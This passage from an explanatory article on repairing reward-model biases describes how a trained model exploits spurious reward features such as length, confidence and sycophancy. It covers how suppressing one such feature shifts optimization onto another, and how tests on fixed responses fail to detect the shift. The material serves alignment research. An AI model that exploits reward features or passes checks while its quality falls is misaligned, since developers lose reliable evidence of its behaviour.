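and a remainder, φ − φ∥. Each part contributes separately to the reward. Training requires the part along ψ to predict the preference. In the strict version, it also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both options, so that a feature unrelated to the reason, such as color, can't explain the choice. A looser version requires only that the remainder matter less than the reason.

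With two training tasks, the strict version picked the right behavior on the picking task 82% of the time after the experimenters swapped the colors, compared with 60% for ordinary training on the same comparisons. Adding the reasons only as a second prediction target gave 62%, so the benefit came from restricting the remainder. The strict version still reached 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs.

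With four training tasks, the advantage nearly disappeared, at an average of 88% against 86%. The larger cube was red in two of these tasks and blue in the other two, so the ordinary model already had comparisons that contradicted a general preference for either color. When the models worked from camera images, however, reasons helped a great deal even with four tasks, raising accuracy after the color swap from 53% to 96% on the picking task.

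A script wrote all of these reasons, and they were always true. A human annotator, however, may choose a response for its layout and sincerely report choosing it because it was clearer. The method also needs a representation in which the reason corresponds to a usable direction. That is plausible for the size of a cube, but "because it is correct" may not correspond to any single direction in a representation of text, since what makes an answer about eggs correct has little in common with what makes a proof correct.

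## How can we tell whether a bias has been removed or has moved elsewhere?

To tell whether a bias has been removed or has moved elsewhere, a developer has to optimize against the repaired reward model and measure the resulting responses, including features the repair didn't target. Scores on a fixed set of test responses can't distinguish the two outcomes. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues this with two theorems, a training experiment and a survey of published repairs. The title is the paper's term for optimization shifting to another spurious feature when a developer suppresses one.

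### How suppressing one feature strengthens another

Suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length, one per unit of confidence and one per unit of quality, where a unit is one standard deviation among the starting model's responses. Longer responses contain more hedges, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Longer responses are also slightly better, so length and quality have a correlation of 0.3. Confidence and quality are unrelated.

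If the features follow a bell curve, training with a drift penalty of strength β moves the average of feature j by

(1/β) · Σₖ corr(j, k) · cₖ,

where cₖ is the number of points per unit of feature k. With β = 1, the averages move as follows:

| Feature | Shift with the original reward | Shift without the reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

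The reward for confidence is one point per unit in both columns, but the shift in confidence doubles. The reward for length had limited that shift, because the longer responses it favored contained more hedges. Quality improves less than before, because some of the earlier gain came from favoring longer responses.

### Why a test on fixed responses passes

Many repairs estimate the reward model's reliance on a feature with a regression on a set of test responses, then subtract it:

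r′ = r − g · φ,

where φ is the amount of the feature in a response and g is its coefficient in the regression. Anyone who repeats the regression on the same responses with r′ will get a coefficient of exactly zero for that feature and the old coefficients for all the others. This follows from the algebra of regression, so it holds whatever the repaired reward does in training. In the example, the test would correctly report that length now earns nothing and that confidence still earns one point, and the developer would have no hint that confidence is about to double.

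Real reward models aren't linear, so g also depends on which responses the developer tests. *Reward Bias Substitution* includes a simulation with a curved reward in which only the test responses change. With one set, the repair penalizes the feature and lowers true quality after training. With a set that averages 1.5 units less of the feature, the same procedure rewards the feature and raises true quality.

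### Sorting the outcomes

The paper classifies a repair by comparing two models trained from the same starting model with the same drift penalty, one against the original reward and the other against the repaired reward.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
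| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column covers changes in either direction, so it includes more cases than its labels suggest. If length and flattery were correlated in the starting model, removing a reward for length would also reduce flattery, and this would still be classified in the table as contaminated success or substitution. A developer should therefore check the sign of each change as well as the label.

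### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem is an impossibility result. It holds the reward model, the repair and the test responses constant and varies only the starting model. In all four of its cases, the reward model gives points for length, confidence and quality, and the repair removes the points for length:

- If the starting model's longer responses are worse and no more or less confident, the repair succeeds.
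- If they are worse and more confident, the result is a contaminated success.
- If they are slightly better and more confident, it is harmful substitution.
- If they are better and no more or less confident, it is overcorrection.

Scores computed on the test responses don't depend on the starting model, so each score is the same in all four cases. This is true of ranking accuracy and win rates, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response. It is also true if the developer repairs several features at once and checks the result on the same fixed responses.

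The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also applies only when the test responses differ from what the starting model would write. If the starting model wrote them, the developer can estimate how both trained models would behave, without training either, by weighting each response by e^(r/β), once with the original reward r and once with the repaired one. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

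Public benchmarks mostly use responses from other models, so this shortcut is rarely available. The paper cites a study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest language model after PPO.

Scores based on rankings also don't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but affects training as much as halving the drift penalty would. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the rewards, so a repair can alter the trained model just by rescaling them.

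The second theorem shows that a developer can always identify the outcome if they know the average true quality and the average of every listed spurious feature in both trained models' responses. The proof is short because the table consists of those averages. The theorem is useful mainly for specifying what to measure, but its requirements are demanding, since the developer needs a complete list of spurious features and a measure of true quality.

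The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded and that features can vary independently. The second assumption is only roughly true of text, since a five-word answer can't contain twenty bullet points. The theorem applies only to averages, and average length might not change if a repair made half the responses curt and the other half rambling. Both results also apply to DPO, with some restrictions, because the reward implied by a DPO-trained model can replace the reward model's score.

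### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and changed the reward to

r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. These are the averages without a penalty and with the strongest one:

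| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so a developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change the starting model's confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

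This is harmful substitution by the paper's definitions, since confidence changed and quality fell. It's less clear that the shift to confidence caused the drop in quality. Accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and a model pushed to be brief may have less room to work out an answer. Overcorrection with a small side effect on confidence would produce the same pattern.

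The penalty may also have been much larger than the bias. The researchers set λ by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length, and Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the newer reward models that barely favor longer responses when the prompt is the same. The experiment may therefore have introduced a bias toward short responses more than it removed one toward long responses. Subtracting only the measured reliance on length might do less harm.

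Sycophancy did not change significantly, although there was reason to expect it to. In a separate study, the researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty might be expected to favor endorsement. The training experiment measured sycophancy by how often the model flips its answer, so the two findings don't contradict each other. They do suggest that when training changes one feature, any correlated feature should be measured too, because the correlation may not predict how it will change.

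### Thirty repairs without the necessary evidence

Post-hoc reward calibration, a published method for correcting length bias, shows how a good test score can mislead. It fits a smooth curve to reward against length, then subtracts the curve from the reward. Fein and colleagues applied it to five reward models and pooled the responses to all their AlpacaEval prompts. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

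But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The four newer reward models all ended up penalizing length. On GSM8K math problems, the calibration instead made all four favor length more strongly than before. When AllenAI's model picked the best of 64 solutions, its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning and finds that none reports the evidence needed to certify that the repair succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared only when the researchers retested the methods. Another twelve evaluated a trained model or selected responses and found an improvement, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen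 did not measure true quality after optimization. None of the 30 measured confidence after optimization, even though penalizing length discourages hedging.

The survey undermines the claim that a method has removed a bias when the evidence is that one correlation shrank on a benchmark. It doesn't show that the repairs failed. The twelve with measured improvements may all be successes, and a developer who only wants better responses may be content with a contaminated success. The paper also applies its own standard to earlier work.

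### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues repair the reward model's internal representation instead of its score. To find the direction for length, they give the reward model correct math solutions and longer rewrites of the same solutions. For each one they record h, the list of numbers in the final layer at the last token, from which the model computes its score. They average h over the long solutions, subtract the average over the short ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. When the model scores a new response, they replace h with

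h′ = h − (p·h) p.

The number p·h measures how strongly the response shows the feature. If the score is a weighted sum of the entries in h, with weights v, the new score is

v·h − (v·p)(p·h).

This has the same form as r − g·φ, but the measure of the feature comes from the reward model's own representation. The method can therefore handle features that a script can't count. It can remove either a penalty or a bonus, depending on the sign of v·p, and it needs only a few hundred examples and no retraining.

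The first column of results below gives accuracy on GSM8K when the correct solution is the verbose one. The other two columns are for best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval, for which the researchers computed new directions from the longest and shortest responses to other prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean that, after adjusting for length, the repaired model's selections were no better than the original model's.

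| Reward model | Verbose correct solution preferred | Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | Win rate after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 83.7% → 46.6% | 0.17 → 0.01 | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 0.09 → 0.04 | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 0.07 → 0.03 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.13 → 0.09 | 51.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | −0.06 → −0.01 | 46.2% |

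When the correct solution was concise, the four newer models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to around chance in both cases, since removing a direction can't give a model the ability to recognize correct math.

The results for AllenAI's model show how much the verdict depends on the test. After the repair, its accuracy on verbose solutions rose by 19 points. The repair had removed a penalty on long responses, so the correlation between the model's rewards and length on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44. A developer who checked only that correlation would conclude that the bias had got worse. On AlpacaEval, the model selected worse responses than before the repair.

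Removing a direction also nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging, and the effect extended beyond the phrase the researchers had used to find that direction. The removal changed which response the reward model preferred in 257 comparisons from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty in the newly preferred responses at 3.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.4 for the previously preferred ones.

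The results are less consistent for the third bias that Fein and colleagues call tractable, a preference for answers in a particular position, such as option A. On multiple-choice math questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

### Why agreement resists, and whether style does

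Fein and colleagues built the agreement direction from answers that matched a user's suggestion and answers that didn't. Removing it from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced both harmful and helpful agreement on one set of reasoning questions. Where the model would otherwise have ranked the right answer first, it followed a user's wrong suggestion in 16.0% of cases, down from 36.5%. Where it would otherwise have been wrong and the user was right, it followed the user in 16.8% of cases, down from 57.0%. On multiple-choice math, AllenAI's model got worse in both respects, following wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and right ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

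When a model follows a user's suggestion, its answer matches the user's whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so a direction for matching includes both cases. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed avoids this problem only by requiring a separate judgment that the user is wrong.

Fein and colleagues looked for independent support for their division of biases. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish two groups of responses using the reward model's representation, removed the direction the classifier used, and trained a new classifier. The table gives the range of AUC across the five reward models. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

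| Groups to separate | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Correct answer in one position or another | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The row for agreement fits the account given by Fein and colleagues, since even the first classifier often did little better than chance. The row for model style, meaning how much more probable a response is under one language model than under a panel of others, fits less well. They class style with agreement as a bias that is hard to remove by linear methods, but its figures resemble those for position, which they consider tractable. They argue that style is entangled with content and varies with the prompt. This is plausible but untested,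 and they report no attempt to remove a style direction.

We also don't know how much of the style effect is a bias. Across 4,800 responses, the correlations between style and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest, at 0.18 to 0.37, were with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses in that style, but those responses may simply have been better.

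### What a proper check involves

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using the repaired reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement-learning run, then reporting how true quality and the other features change, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer should also report the spread of the rewards before and after the repair, and repeat the check with at least two starting models from different families.

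If quality falls after the full repair, the developer can apply it at partial strength. If half strength, for example, improves on the original reward, the full repair overcorrected. If no partial strength does, the feature was probably carrying useful information.

Best-of-N takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Fein and colleagues' AlpacaEval check used 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, or 32,768 responses from a 1-billion-parameter model. The experiment with the length penalty took twelve reinforcement-learning runs for one starting model and one reward model. In best-of-N, the original and repaired reward models can score the same responses, so testing a second repair adds mostly scoring, while adding a second starting model roughly doubles the work. But best-of-64 can only choose among responses that the starting model already writes, so it may miss problems that appear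 with longer training.

Measuring quality can cost more than generating the responses. A script can mark math answers, but open-ended responses need human or AI judges, who may share the bias under repair. Even Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 check falls short of the recommendations, since it tracked length and quality but not confidence or sycophancy. (Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, and the survey counts this method among the five with a drop in quality, because of AllenAI's model.)

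Detailed tests on fixed responses can catch some side effects before anyone trains a language model, as they did when Wang and colleagues broke down their benchmark results by topic. These tests can't rule out other side effects, and a check after optimization covers only the features the developer chose to measure. A developer who tracked length, confidence and sycophancy would not notice if the responses had filled up with jargon.
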